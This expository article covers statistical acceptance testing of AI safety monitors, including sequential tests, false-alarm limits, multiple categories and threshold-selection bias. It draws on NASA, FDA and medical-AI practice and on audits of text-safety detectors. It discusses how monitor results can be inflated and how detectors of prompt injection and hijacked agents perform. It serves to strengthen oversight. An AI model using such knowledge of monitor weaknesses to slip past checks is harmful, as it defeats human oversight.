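Suppose a tester plans to try 59 cases and, if the monitor has not yet passed, to continue to 93, 124, 153 and then 181, each time allowing the number of misses in the table. Each stage has a wrong-pass rate of at most 5%, but a monitor with a true detection rate of exactly 95% has an 11.7% chance of passing at one of the five stages. If the tester recalculated the ordinary bound after every case and kept testing indefinitely, this monitor would eventually pass with certainty.

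A sequential test allows repeated looks without this inflation. The best-known one is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester names a rate that is too low, here 95%, and a rate that is clearly good, here 98%. A running score then measures how much better the good rate explains the results so far:

1. The score starts at 1.
2. Each hit multiplies it by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.032.
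3. Each miss multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4.
4. The monitor passes when the score reaches 20 and fails when it drops to 0.2.

A monitor with no misses passes after 97 cases. One miss offsets about 29 hits, so a monitor with one miss passes after 127 cases. A monitor fails immediately if it misses two of the first nine cases.

The limit of 20 comes from a gambling argument. If the true rate is 95%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.0316 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. The probability is lower for a monitor below 95%, because the game is then worse than fair. The same argument in reverse limits the chance of failing a 98% monitor to 1 in 5.

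Wald's own limits are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α is the permitted chance of a wrong pass and β that of a wrong failure. With α at 5% and β at 20%, they are 16 and 0.21. These limits are approximations, and a pass at 16 guarantees only that the chance of a wrong pass is at most 6.25%. For a safety test, the slightly stricter limit of 20 seems worth the extra cases.

With the limits of 20 and 0.2, a monitor with a true detection rate of 98% passes about 86% of the time, and the sequential test needs about 190 cases on average. A fixed test with a similar pass rate (85%) needs 260 cases and allows seven misses. The difference is larger for poor monitors. At a true rate of 95%, the sequential test ends after about 105 cases on average. A single test can run much longer than the average, so testers usually set a maximum. If they don't accept monitors that reach the maximum without passing,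 the limit on wrong passes still holds.

Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* applies Wald's test to AI agents and reports a 78% cut in the number of trials. Anyone who borrows its formulas for a monitor should check which null hypothesis they use. *AgentAssay* tests whether an agent has got worse, so its null hypothesis is that the agent is fine, which means α limits false failures and β limits false passes. A team that set α to 5% to limit false passes, and β to 10%, would accept twice as many bad monitors as it intended.

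Wald's test decides between two named rates, whereas a confidence sequence gives a new lower bound on the true rate after every case. With 95% probability, none of these bounds ever exceeds the true rate, so the tester may stop at any time, for any reason, and report the current one. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to stop sampling answers from a model as soon as the interval for the error rate lies entirely above or below the permitted limit. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for certifying a language model's most frequent answer, under any stopping rule that depends on the data.

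This flexibility requires more cases. One simple confidence sequence averages Wald's score over all possible detection rates instead of using only the score for 98%. It needs 158 cases without a miss before its lower bound reaches 95%, compared with 97 for the sequential test above and 59 for a fixed test. Other versions need fewer, but none can go below 59. A confidence sequence therefore makes sense when each case is expensive and the tester doesn't know in advance when testing will stop. If the tester has already collected the harmful outputs, a fixed test on all of them is simpler and usually stronger.

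### Trying again after a failure

A developer whose monitor fails may collect fresh cases and test it again. Each test on its own passes a monitor at the required rate at most 5% of the time, but the chances add up:

| Separate tests | Chance of at least one pass at exactly the required rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 5% |
| 2 | up to 10% |
| 5 | up to 23% |
| 10 | up to 40% |
| 20 | up to 64% |

The five-test figure is 1 − 0.95^5. An outsider who sees only the successful report cannot tell whether earlier attempts failed, which is a good reason to require developers to register every attempt before it begins.

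Changing the monitor between attempts doesn't remove the problem. A new test is justified if a retrained version really is better. But if the true detection rate of five successive versions stays at the required rate, the chance that at least one of them passes is still about 23%.

A developer can plan for retries by dividing the 5% among them in advance. The first attempt might use 2.5%, the second 1.25%, the third 0.625%, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5% regardless of the number of attempts. For a required rate of 95%, the first three attempts need 72, 86 and 99 cases without a miss. Each further attempt adds only 13 or 14 cases to the minimum.

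### Several kinds of harm

Most monitors screen for more than one kind of harm, and a single overall rate can hide a weak category. Suppose a test contains 900 phishing messages and 100 answers about biological weapons. The monitor catches 895 of the phishing messages and 70 of the weapons answers. It misses only 35 of the 1,000 cases, so it passes if the required rate is 95%, even though it lets through 30% of the more dangerous category.

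Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that for any weighted average that counts at least two categories, one system can score higher than another overall but lower on the category that matters most. The remedy is to compute a separate bound and set a separate required rate for each critical category, so that a high score in one cannot make up for a failure in another.

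Several bounds that each have 95% confidence do not give 95% confidence that all of them are correct. The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of categories. With ten categories, each bound then needs 99.5% confidence, and the smallest test for a required rate of 95% grows from 59 to 104 cases per category. The Holm-Bonferroni method, which Bhardwaj uses for sets of tests, gives the same overall guarantee but loses somewhat less statistical power. It applies the full correction to the category with the strongest evidence and relaxes the standard step by step for the others.

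Whether a correction is necessary depends on how the operator uses the results. If the operator will use the monitor only when every category passes, the wrong-pass rate needs no correction. A monitor that is inadequate in biology can be accepted only if it passes the biology test, which happens at most 5% of the time, whatever its results in the other nine categories. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. A correction is needed if the operator will instead rely on the monitor in whichever categories pass, because a monitor that is inadequate in all ten has up to a 40% chance of wrongly passing at least one. It is also needed if the developer publishes all ten bounds and wants people to trust them together.

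A good monitor may well fail if it must pass a separate test in every category. A monitor with a true rate of 98% in all ten categories has a 3% chance of passing all ten tests of 181 cases each. At a true rate of 99%, the chance is 69%. A developer with many categories therefore needs either a much larger test for each category or a monitor whose true rate is well above the required rate.

Some categories have too few test cases to judge whether the monitor passes. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) tests a small model that looks for malicious instructions hidden in retrieved documents. The model caught 99.4% of the 311 clearly malicious examples. Only six examples were in the middle category, "suspicious", and the model identified one of them correctly. The Wilson interval for that category runs from 3.0% to 56.4%, and Rai calls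 the estimate too noisy to support a strong claim.

The result is also better than one in six suggests, because the model labelled four of the other five as malicious and so flagged five of the six. But five out of six supports a lower bound of only 41.8%, and even six out of six would have supported only 60.7%. The category therefore could not have met a required lower bound of 95%, and the developer could have known this before running the test.

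The method in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) classifies nothing if either class has fewer cases than the minimum. Bayizere's acceptance test likewise gave no result for 38 combinations of language and urgency because they had too few distinct sentences. Marking such a category "not tested" is more useful than giving a percentage, and it stops an empty row from counting as a pass.

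### The limit on false alarms

A monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% and passes every test described so far. Bayizere's original acceptance rule measured only recall on critical cases, and one version of the classifier passed with 97.5% by also labelling 7,633 of the 7,793 merely urgent examples as critical. The rule rejected another version that still distinguished all three levels of urgency. All the examples came from nine distinct sentences, so the figures are weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform on patients, but they clearly show the problem with measuring only recall.

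An acceptance test must therefore also require the upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate to be at or below a stated limit. The calculation is the same as for misses on harmful outputs, but uses false alarms on harmless ones. Showing a false-alarm rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence requires at least 299 harmless outputs if the monitor raises no false alarms, or 473 if it raises one. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 2,995 harmless outputs, with no false alarms.

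The numbers of harmful and harmless outputs need to be planned separately, because a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. One of the datasets in *SafeRestore* failed because it had only 13 positive examples. Harmless outputs are usually easy to collect, so the number of harmful ones tends to limit what a test can show.

The monitor must meet both requirements at the same alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful outputs but also flags more harmless ones, so meeting each requirement at a different threshold would not show that the monitor can meet both at once. Because the monitor must meet both to pass, each bound can stay at 95% confidence, as it can when there are several categories of harm. However, a good monitor is more likely to fail when it must meet both. If it has an independent 80% chance of meeting each requirement, it has a 64% chance of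 meeting both.

### Why most flags can still be wrong

The false-alarm limit has to be much stricter than it looks, because harmful outputs are rare. With detection rate D, false-alarm rate F and a share π of outputs that are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

precision = π · D / (π · D + (1 − π) · F)

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of harmful outputs and flags 1% of harmless ones. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, a million outputs contain 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. The monitor flags 95 of the harmful outputs and about 9,999 of the harmless ones, so only 0.94% of its flags are correct. A reviewer reads about 105 false alarms for each correct flag.

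Test sets conceal this because they contain far more harm than real traffic does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of systems for detecting hijacked AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that mixed harmless and harmful cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They then tested their own detectors at more realistic attack rates. One detector gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session 88% of the time, which looks respectable by this common measure of ranking. When 2% of sessions were attacks, however, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one.

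By the formula, the same error rates would give that detector a precision of about 80% in a test set that was half attacks, but about 0.4% if one session in 1,000 were an attack. Abbasi and colleagues found that precision at a 2% attack rate also ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. A bound on the false-alarm rate, like one on the detection rate, therefore applies only to the population of outputs that the tester sampled.

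When harm is rare, precision is roughly π · D/F. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% improves precision by only about 4%, while halving the false-alarm rate nearly doubles it. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check whether citations are genuine, found the same pattern. If 2% of citations are false, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0%. Two DeepSeek models that detect at least 89% of false citations have a precision below 3%, because they also flag many genuine ones. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, therefore reports precision at a stated rate of harm, along with the share of harmful cases the monitor misses.

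If the monitor in the example withholds whatever it flags, the drawback of its low precision is that users lose about 1% of harmless answers. Precision matters most when people have to review the flagged outputs. If reviewers can handle 1,000 flags per million outputs, the false-alarm rate must be no higher than about 0.09%, and showing this with 95% confidence requires about 3,300 harmless outputs with no false alarms. If the operator wants half of all flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate must be below 0.01%, and the test needs about 31,500 harmless outputs, again with no false alarms.

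## Who accepts detectors by a lower bound, and do AI developers?

NASA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use lower bounds to decide whether a detector is good enough. NASA applies them to inspections for cracks in spacecraft parts, and the FDA applies them to rapid tests for COVID-19 and influenza. Some developers of medical AI follow similar rules. Practice is less settled for monitors that screen text. An outside audit and a large benchmark from 2026 both measure detection rates, but neither sets a minimum.

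### Crack inspections at NASA

A crack in a fracture-critical part could kill someone or destroy a spacecraft. Inspectors look for these cracks with methods that leave the part intact, such as ultrasound and X-rays. NASA requires 95% confidence that an inspection finds at least 90% of cracks of a stated size, which engineers shorten to "90/95". *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes how inspectors could meet this requirement under the 2019 edition of NASA's standard. The current edition is *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (2023).

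The simplest demonstration uses at least 29 specimens, each with a flaw of the same target size. With 29, the inspector has to find every flaw, because finding 28 gives a lower bound of only 84.6%. Even an inspector who finds 98% of such flaws in the long run has only a 56% chance of finding all 29.

A more informative method uses 40 to 60 flaws of different sizes. Analysts model how the detection rate rises with size and estimate the smallest flaw that the inspector finds at 90/95. Both methods test how well a particular inspector performs with a particular technique.

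NASA can rank cracks by size, but AI developers have no comparable scale for harmful text. Larger cracks normally produce stronger signals, so a test at the target size also provides evidence about larger ones. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022) explain in *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* that when engineers calculate how long a part will last, they assume it already has a crack of the largest size most qualified inspectors might miss, in the worst possible place. An AI operator can't easily name a level of harm below which a miss is safe, or assume that a monitor that catches subtle attacks will also catch blatant ones.

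The test cases can come from outside the company that makes the part. An early interim version of the standard, NASA's *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture Critical Metallic Components*, tells developers to borrow specimens from NASA or other government departments when they are available, and otherwise to build or buy them. The flaws in the specimens must represent the size, type, location and orientation of the flaws that matter in the real part, or the results must be transferable to those flaws.

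NASA also requires testers to measure false alarms, which takes specimens or areas without flaws. The 2019 standard sets no maximum false alarm rate, so each project agrees on a limit with the responsible NASA authority. Koshti and colleagues recommend a rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence.

### When 29 flaws are too many

Many NASA projects struggle to produce even 29 suitable flaws. Koshti and colleagues therefore propose a method that uses the strength of each signal instead of only recording a hit or a miss, and they provide tables for samples of 10 to 30 flaws. A signal far above the alarm threshold is better evidence of reliable detection than one that barely exceeds it, though both count as hits.

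If the signals follow a normal distribution, the calculation takes three steps:

1. Measure the signal from each flaw and calculate the mean and standard deviation.
2. Multiply the standard deviation by a factor that depends on the sample size. For 90/95, it is about 2.36 with ten flaws and 1.78 with thirty.
3. Subtract the result from the mean. The inspection meets 90/95 if its alarm threshold is at or below this value.

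A monitor also gives each output a score, so a developer with only ten harmful outputs could use the same method, but only if the scores follow the distribution it assumes. Signals from similar cracks may well form a bell curve, but a monitor's scores may fall into two groups, with most harmful outputs near 1 and an unfamiliar type of attack near 0. A developer who saw ten high scores could infer little about how many outputs belong to the second group. Even for cracks, NASA requires the responsible authority to approve each use of the method until it becomes part of NASA's standard.

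Some inspections don't require a separate test of every inspector. Parker and colleagues describe studies in which several inspectors independently examine specimens with flaws of many sizes. Analysts estimate the 90/95 flaw size for each inspector, then use the average and spread of those estimates to choose a size that most trained inspectors should be able to detect. One worked example has ten inspectors and 60 flaws. Estimating each inspector's flaw size separately reveals poor performance that a pooled detection rate could hide, since two excellent inspectors could compensate for a poor one.

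The resulting sizes still depend on the specimens. According to the interim standard, NASA's published values came mainly from tests on flat aluminium panels early in the Space Shuttle programme. An engineer who wants to use them for a part that differs significantly from those panels must document why the two inspections are similar enough. If that isn't possible, NASA may require new tests.

### Tests for infectious diseases

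*Medical Devices; Immunology and Microbiology Devices; Classification of the Simple Point-of-Care Device* (2026), published in the Federal Register, is the FDA's rule for simple COVID-19 tests that health workers use near the patient, without sending a sample to a laboratory. The FDA first approved the rule's conditions for a test from Quidel in March 2023 and added them to federal regulations in June 2026.

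The rule concerns positive percent agreement, which is the share of samples positive on an accepted molecular test that the new device also finds positive. It resembles a detection rate, but the molecular test takes the place of certain knowledge about who is infected. A manufacturer can meet the rule in either of two ways:

- The lower end of the two-sided 95% interval is at least 80%, and the manufacturer takes appropriate measures against missed infections, such as labelling negative results as presumptive.
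- The lower end is at least 70%, and the manufacturer adds further measures, such as repeat testing.

Because the interval is two-sided, its lower end is a 97.5% lower bound. The FDA therefore requires more confidence in the detection rate than NASA does, but it accepts a lower rate.

The required rate also depends on what happens after a negative result. If two tests of the same infected person were independent, a device with a 70% detection rate would catch 91% of infections in two attempts. The real gain depends on how closely the two results are related. Similarly, an operator that runs a second check on everything a monitor lets through could reasonably accept a lower detection rate from the monitor.

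The FDA sets no number of samples, but it requires enough for the device to meet one of the two limits. By the exact method, a device tested on 100 positive samples has to detect at least 89 to meet the 80% limit, or 80 to meet the 70% limit. The two criteria do not include a formula, and a device that detects 88 would meet the 80% limit with a Wilson interval. The manufacturer must write its statistical analysis plan before the study, which should stop it from choosing the formula after seeing the results.

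The manufacturer must recruit study patients at several sites, from a geographically diverse population, and the study must reflect the virus strains in circulation at the time. The intended operators must use the device in a realistic setting. The label must state which variant was common during the study and warn that new variants may affect performance. After approval, the manufacturer must keep checking for mutations and immediately tell the FDA if a new strain affects the device's expected performance.

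In a public health emergency, the FDA can also notify manufacturers that characterized virus samples are available. Manufacturers then have 30 days to have their devices tested on those samples, under a protocol that the FDA finds acceptable, and must later publish the results on the label. This lets the FDA check a device on samples that its maker did not select.

| Rule | Lower bound must reach | Confidence level of the bound | Sample | Source of the test cases |
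|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, one crack size | 90% | 95% | At least 29 flawed specimens | Government loan if available, otherwise built or bought |
| FDA, COVID-19 test | 80% | 97.5% | No fixed number | Patients at several sites |
| FDA, COVID-19 test with further measures | 70% | 97.5% | No fixed number | Patients at several sites |

FDA's *Microbiology Devices; Reclassification of Influenza Virus Antigen Detection Test Systems* (2017) placed rapid influenza tests under special controls. According to the text reproduced by Innolitics, a medical-device consultancy, a test's observed agreement with positive results must be at least 80%, and the lower end of the 95% interval must be at least 70%. For negative results, the minimums are 95% and 90%, so the rule limits false alarms as well as misses.

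The lower-bound condition matters most in small tests, and the observed-rate condition in large ones. A device that detects 24 of 30 positive samples reaches 80% but fails because its lower bound is well below 70%. One that detects 740 of 1,000 has a lower bound above 70% but fails because its observed rate is only 74%. A developer could apply the same two conditions to monitors, so that a monitor only slightly better than the minimum would not pass just because the test was very large.

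### Medical AI

Such rules are already used for machine learning in medical AI. *How many cases to power an AUC analysis?* (Shrestha and Dahal, 2026), written by two consultants, explains how to plan a test in which the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval must reach a fixed limit. It reports that the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices discusses such intervals together with performance goals set in advance. The draft is not binding, but companies can use it to plan their studies.

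Their example uses the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. From an automated search of FDA submission summaries, they estimate that the average device had an observed AUC of 0.93 and an acceptance limit of 0.89. The search was exploratory, so these averages are only a rough guide to what companies submit.

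For a device with a true AUC of 0.93 and a required lower limit of 0.90, Shrestha and Dahal calculate that a study needs about 624 cases, half of them positive, to have an 80% chance of passing. With 250 cases, the chance is about 42%. If the true AUC is only 0.91, the study needs about 7,190 cases for an 80% chance. As with detection rates, a test needs many more cases when the true value is only slightly above the requirement.

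However, a high AUC does not guarantee a high detection rate, because AUC measures how well the device ranks cases, not how it performs at the threshold in use. Shrestha and Dahal therefore advise companies to report performance at the operating threshold as well. Bayizere's symptom classifier and the diagnostic agent of Qiu and colleagues, the two AI systems described earlier that had to reach a lower limit on a proportion, were also medical.

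### An audit of a commercial text-safety service

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, audits Tuteliq Detect, a service that online platforms can use to screen messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. The audit is the most detailed of the 2026 tests of text monitors. The messages come from users, so the service's detection rates do not directly apply to a monitor of AI outputs, but the statistical problem is the same.

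The test set contains 2,332 synthetic messages and conversations, 1,179 harmful and 1,153 harmless, in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. Claude and Gemini models wrote nearly all of them. Tuzhykov deliberately made the harmless ones hard to classify. Some are realistic bank warnings or job offers, and others copy most of a harmful message but leave out the request for money, the pressure or the secrecy. A GPT model labelled every case without seeing the intended label. Tuzhykov then reviewed the disagreements and a sample of the other cases, and excluded 68 cases.

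The main results cover English messages in six categories, with about 120 harmful and 115 harmless cases in each. The intervals are two-sided 95% Wilson intervals.

| Category | Detection rate and interval | Upper limit on false-alarm rate | Lower limit on precision if 1% of messages are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 84.9% (77.4–90.2%) | 3.2% | 19.5% |
| Recruitment of money mules | 94.1% (88.3–97.1%) | 6.1% | 12.8% |
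| Social engineering | 92.5% (86.4–96.0%) | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Romance scams | 85.5% (78.0–90.7%) | 3.2% | 20.0% |
| Gambling harm | 85.6% (78.1–90.8%) | 3.2% | 20.0% |
| Bullying | 89.1% (82.2–93.5%) | 6.1% | 11.9% |

The last column gives the precision calculated from the lower limit on detection and the upper limit on false alarms. Each limit is wrong in roughly 2.5% of tests, so this precision is too high in at most about 5% of them.

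In the payment-fraud category, the service raised no false alarms, so its observed precision was 100%. But 115 harmless messages are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. If one message in 100 is harmful, that rate and the lower limit on detection would give a precision of 19.5%, meaning about four in five flags would be wrong. Using the observed detection rate instead would raise precision only to about 21%, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from false alarms. A stronger claim about precision would mainly require testing more harmless messages.

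Tuzhykov sets no required rate, so the service neither passes nor fails. None of the six categories would have met NASA's 90/95 rule in the main run. The closest was money-mule recruitment, where the published rates imply that the service caught 111 of 118 harmful messages. That gives a one-sided lower bound of about 89%.

Tuzhykov then ran the same cases twice more. In the third run, the service caught about 113 of the 118, which gives a lower bound of about 91% and would have passed. The software had the same version identifier each time, but its decisions differed between runs for 3.2% of all cases. Tuzhykov treated the first run as the primary result and reported the others separately, but a developer free to choose among the three could have reported a pass.

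The category averages also hide large differences. Across all languages, the service flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of reports from third parties about harm to someone else. The audit did not test the special settings that Tuteliq offers for such reports. Detection also varied with the model that wrote the message. It was 93.6% for Claude and 89.5% for Gemini, but only 67.9% (19 of 28) for an English set from a Qwen model that wrote none of the other messages. Tuzhykov concludes that the headline rates may be optimistic for messages written by people.

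The gambling category illustrates Shrestha and Dahal's warning about AUC. The service's risk scores separated harmful from harmless messages perfectly, giving an AUC of 1.000, but the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. A different rule for turning scores into actions could have caught every harmful message in that category without a false alarm.

Frequent updates limit how long any of these results stay useful. New releases of Tuteliq Detect came out almost daily during the study. One release kept the same model and changed only the software around it. The detection rate across all cases rose from 90.5% to 94.3%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 1.6% to 2.4%. The test also supplied extra information about where most of the messages came from, but detection rose even more for messages without it. NASA's interim standard, by contrast, requires the appropriate technical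 authority to approve any process change that affects the reliability of a fracture-critical part.

Tuteliq engaged the company that commissioned and paid for the audit, and provided free access to the service and the testing software. According to Tuzhykov, Tuteliq could correct factual errors in the manuscript but had no editorial control. The test cases and code are available on request, but the service's individual decisions are confidential. Other researchers can therefore repeat the test on a later version but can't check which cases the audited version missed.

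### A large benchmark without intervals

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 openly available monitors on 79,331 English samples, of which 43,393 count as unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen Guard had the highest detection rate, 83.97%. Meta's Llama Guard caught 33.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard caught 24.9%. The benchmark tests the monitors on user prompts, not AI responses, and gives no confidence intervals.

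For the overall rate, the missing interval hardly matters. With so many unsafe samples, the 95% lower bound for Qwen Guard would be about 83.7% if the samples were independent and correctly labelled. Decisions about what to count make a far bigger difference:

- Qwen Guard can label a prompt "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Harsh and colleagues count "controversial" as a flag. If they had counted it as safe, the detection rate would have been 46.75%.
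- Most of the samples come from a dataset with automatic toxicity scores, and the benchmark treats a score above 0.5 as unsafe. Moving that cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 raises Qwen Guard's detection rate from 71.2% to 92.3%.

Harsh and colleagues report both effects, and Qwen Guard has the highest detection rate at every cutoff they tried, so the ranking may be more reliable than the percentages. But someone who saw only a lower bound of 83.7% would think the rate was known more precisely than it is, since the choice of labels can change the rate by more than 20 percentage points.

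Intervals matter more for the smaller categories. Only 173 samples concern suicide and self-harm. Qwen Guard's detection rate on them was 97.7%, which corresponds to 169 detections and a lower bound of 94.7%. Its observed rate is well above 95%, but it would narrowly fail a test that required the lower bound to reach 95%.

The published precision implies that Qwen Guard, which had the highest detection rate, also flagged about 46% of the safe prompts. All of those prompts came from the dataset with automatic scores, so the rate on ordinary traffic could be quite different. But at this setting, Qwen Guard would have failed a test with any realistic limit on false alarms. Harsh and colleagues rank the monitors by detection rate because they consider a miss more dangerous than a false alarm.

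### What developers report about their own monitors

From Anthropic's figures for its Claude Code monitor, readers can calculate approximate lower bounds but cannot tell whether the company set a pass rule in advance.

Some developers give an interval for accuracy instead of the detection rate. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) presents a monitor meant to distinguish harmful user prompts from legitimate questions about Chinese law and regulation. The monitor classified 600 of 607 test prompts correctly, and the paper reports a 95% interval of 97.6% to 99.4% for this accuracy. Accuracy counts both harmful prompts flagged and harmless prompts passed, so it depends on the proportion of each in the test set. If only 37 of the 607 prompts had been harmful and the monitor had missed seven of them, its detection rate would have been 81% with the same accuracy.

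Chen's test set was more balanced than that, with 238 harmless prompts and 369 harmful ones. The monitor raised one false alarm, so it must have missed six harmful prompts and caught 363. Its detection rate was therefore 98.4%, with a lower bound of 96.8%, and the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 2%. By this calculation, the monitor would have passed a test that required a 95% detection rate at 95% confidence.

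But Chen drew the training and test prompts from the same collection, after removing duplicates, so the result applies to prompts like those in that collection. On a broader set of Chinese safety questions, the accuracy of the model behind the monitor fell from 60.3% to 56.8% after the specialized training. Retraining with some general examples mixed in raised it to between 64% and 65%.

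## What can make the bound wrong inside the test itself?

A tester can apply the exact formula correctly and still report a lower bound that is too high. This happens when the developer has adjusted the monitor to suit the test cases, when the tester counts related cases as independent, or when the cases have wrong labels or are easier to catch than real ones.

### Choosing a threshold or a monitor on the test cases

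The binomial calculation assumes that the threshold was fixed before the test, so the bound can be too high if the developer adjusts the threshold to suit the test scores. Suppose a monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.80 misses three harmful test outputs, all with scores of 0.79. The developer lowers the threshold to 0.78 and reports three more hits on the same outputs. In a fresh sample, few harmful outputs may score between 0.78 and 0.80, so the change will probably gain less than it did in the test.

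*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) measured how much sensitivity is overstated when the cutoff score is chosen on the same data used to estimate it. The study pooled 44,503 participants from 100 studies, about 10% of whom had major depression, and drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes. In each sample, the researchers picked the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of people with depression whom the questionnaire flags) and specificity (the share of people without depression whom it clears). This overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people, and by 1.8 points in samples of 1,000, which included about 100 people with depression. There was no such bias when the cutoff was fixed in advance.

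Picking the best of several monitors has a similar effect. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true detection rate of 95%, and their misses are unrelated. On a test of 200 harmful outputs, the best candidate will have an observed rate of 97.6% on average. If a candidate needs a lower bound of at least 95% to pass, each has a 2.6% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 41%.

The simplest remedy is to split the harmful outputs at random before any testing. The developer uses one part, the calibration set, to choose the monitor and threshold, and then runs the final version once on the other part.

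The alternative is to choose a candidate using the test cases and correct for the choice by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of candidates, as with several categories of harm. With 20 candidates, each needs a bound at 99.75% confidence, and the smallest test that can establish a detection rate of 95% with no misses grows from 59 cases to 117. With 100 candidates, it grows to 149. Twenty possible thresholds for one monitor also count as 20 candidates. The correction is valid whether or not the candidates tend to miss the same cases.

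A developer with 117 harmful outputs could instead use 58 to choose a monitor and 59 to test it. If the chosen monitor has a true detection rate of 99%, it has a 55% chance of catching all 59 test cases, but only a 31% chance of catching all 117. But 58 cases may not be enough to find the best of the 20 candidates, whereas the corrected test gives all of them a chance to pass.

The correction also requires knowing how many candidates there were. A developer who reads the misses, rewrites the monitor's instructions and retests it on the same cases has chosen among versions that nobody listed, so a valid bound then requires fresh cases.

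Test sets are hard to keep fresh. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 22 "decision models", which return probabilities instead of text, on whether an agent's proposed action breaks any of 23 rules. Beno sealed a set of 1,108 actions before running any model but, after seeing the first results, tried new models and new wordings of the rules on the same set. As a check, Beno wrote 320 new actions.

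With the fullest wording of the rules, Jev 1.14, one of the leading models, had a detection rate of 98.2% on the reused set and 95.6% on the new one. Its rate also fell with one-sentence rules, from 89.3% to 84.6%, which suggests that the new actions were harder, so reuse may not explain the drop. Beno had run models on the new set before making this comparison, so that set was no longer fresh either.

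### Certifying a limit on false alarms

Harmless outputs can both set the threshold and guarantee a limit on false alarms, if the developer follows a fixed rule. The rule uses order statistics, which are simply the scores sorted by size:

1. Collect harmless outputs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Sort their scores from highest to lowest.
3. Set the threshold at a score whose rank depends only on the number of outputs, the limit and the confidence level. Flag only outputs that score strictly higher.

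For a limit of 5%, the method needs at least 59 harmless outputs. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless outputs exceed. A threshold set at the highest of 59 scores is too low only if all 59 fall below t, which has probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%. As in a zero-miss acceptance test, 58 would be just too few. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), which develops the method for classifiers in general, notes that if the highest score cannot guarantee the limit, no lower score can.

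A larger calibration set allows a lower threshold, which catches more harmful outputs. The arithmetic is the same as for misses in an acceptance test. With 93 harmless outputs, one is allowed to score above the threshold, so the developer can set the threshold at the second-highest score. With 124, two are allowed to score above it.

If the threshold is set so that 5% of the calibration outputs score above it, the true false-alarm rate can still exceed 5%. With 100 outputs, this happens about 62% of the time. The certified threshold for 100 outputs leaves only one above it instead of five, which lowers the chance to 3.7%.

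This threshold depends only on harmless outputs, so the harmful ones are still a valid test of the detection rate, and its lower bound needs no correction.

A developer can safely set a threshold on harmful test cases if they fix the permitted number of misses beforehand, but not if they pick whichever threshold gives the most attractive result. For example, if the developer decides in advance to set the threshold just low enough to flag all 59 harmful calibration outputs, the true detection rate is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Every monitor can reach 95% detection this way, because a low enough threshold flags everything, so a good monitor will differ from a bad one only in how many false alarms it raises at that threshold.

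### Activation monitors at a fixed false-alarm limit

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) applied the order-statistic method to monitors that read a language model's internal activations. Gao set thresholds for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, at 95% confidence, and measured the results on separate test cases.

Gao also reports each monitor's AUROC, also called the AUC, a measure of ranking that developers of medical AI use. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

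The table shows results for monitors that combine activations with the visible text. Only the AgentDojo setting involves an agent that carries out an attack. In the other three, a "detection" means correctly predicting a high-stakes input, a refusal or a failed task.

| What the monitor predicts | Negative calibration cases | AUROC | Detection rate, 5% limit | Detection rate, 10% limit | Actual false-alarm rate, 10% limit |
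|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's input is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| A small Llama model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| An agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| A web agent will fail its task (ST-WebAgentBench) | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

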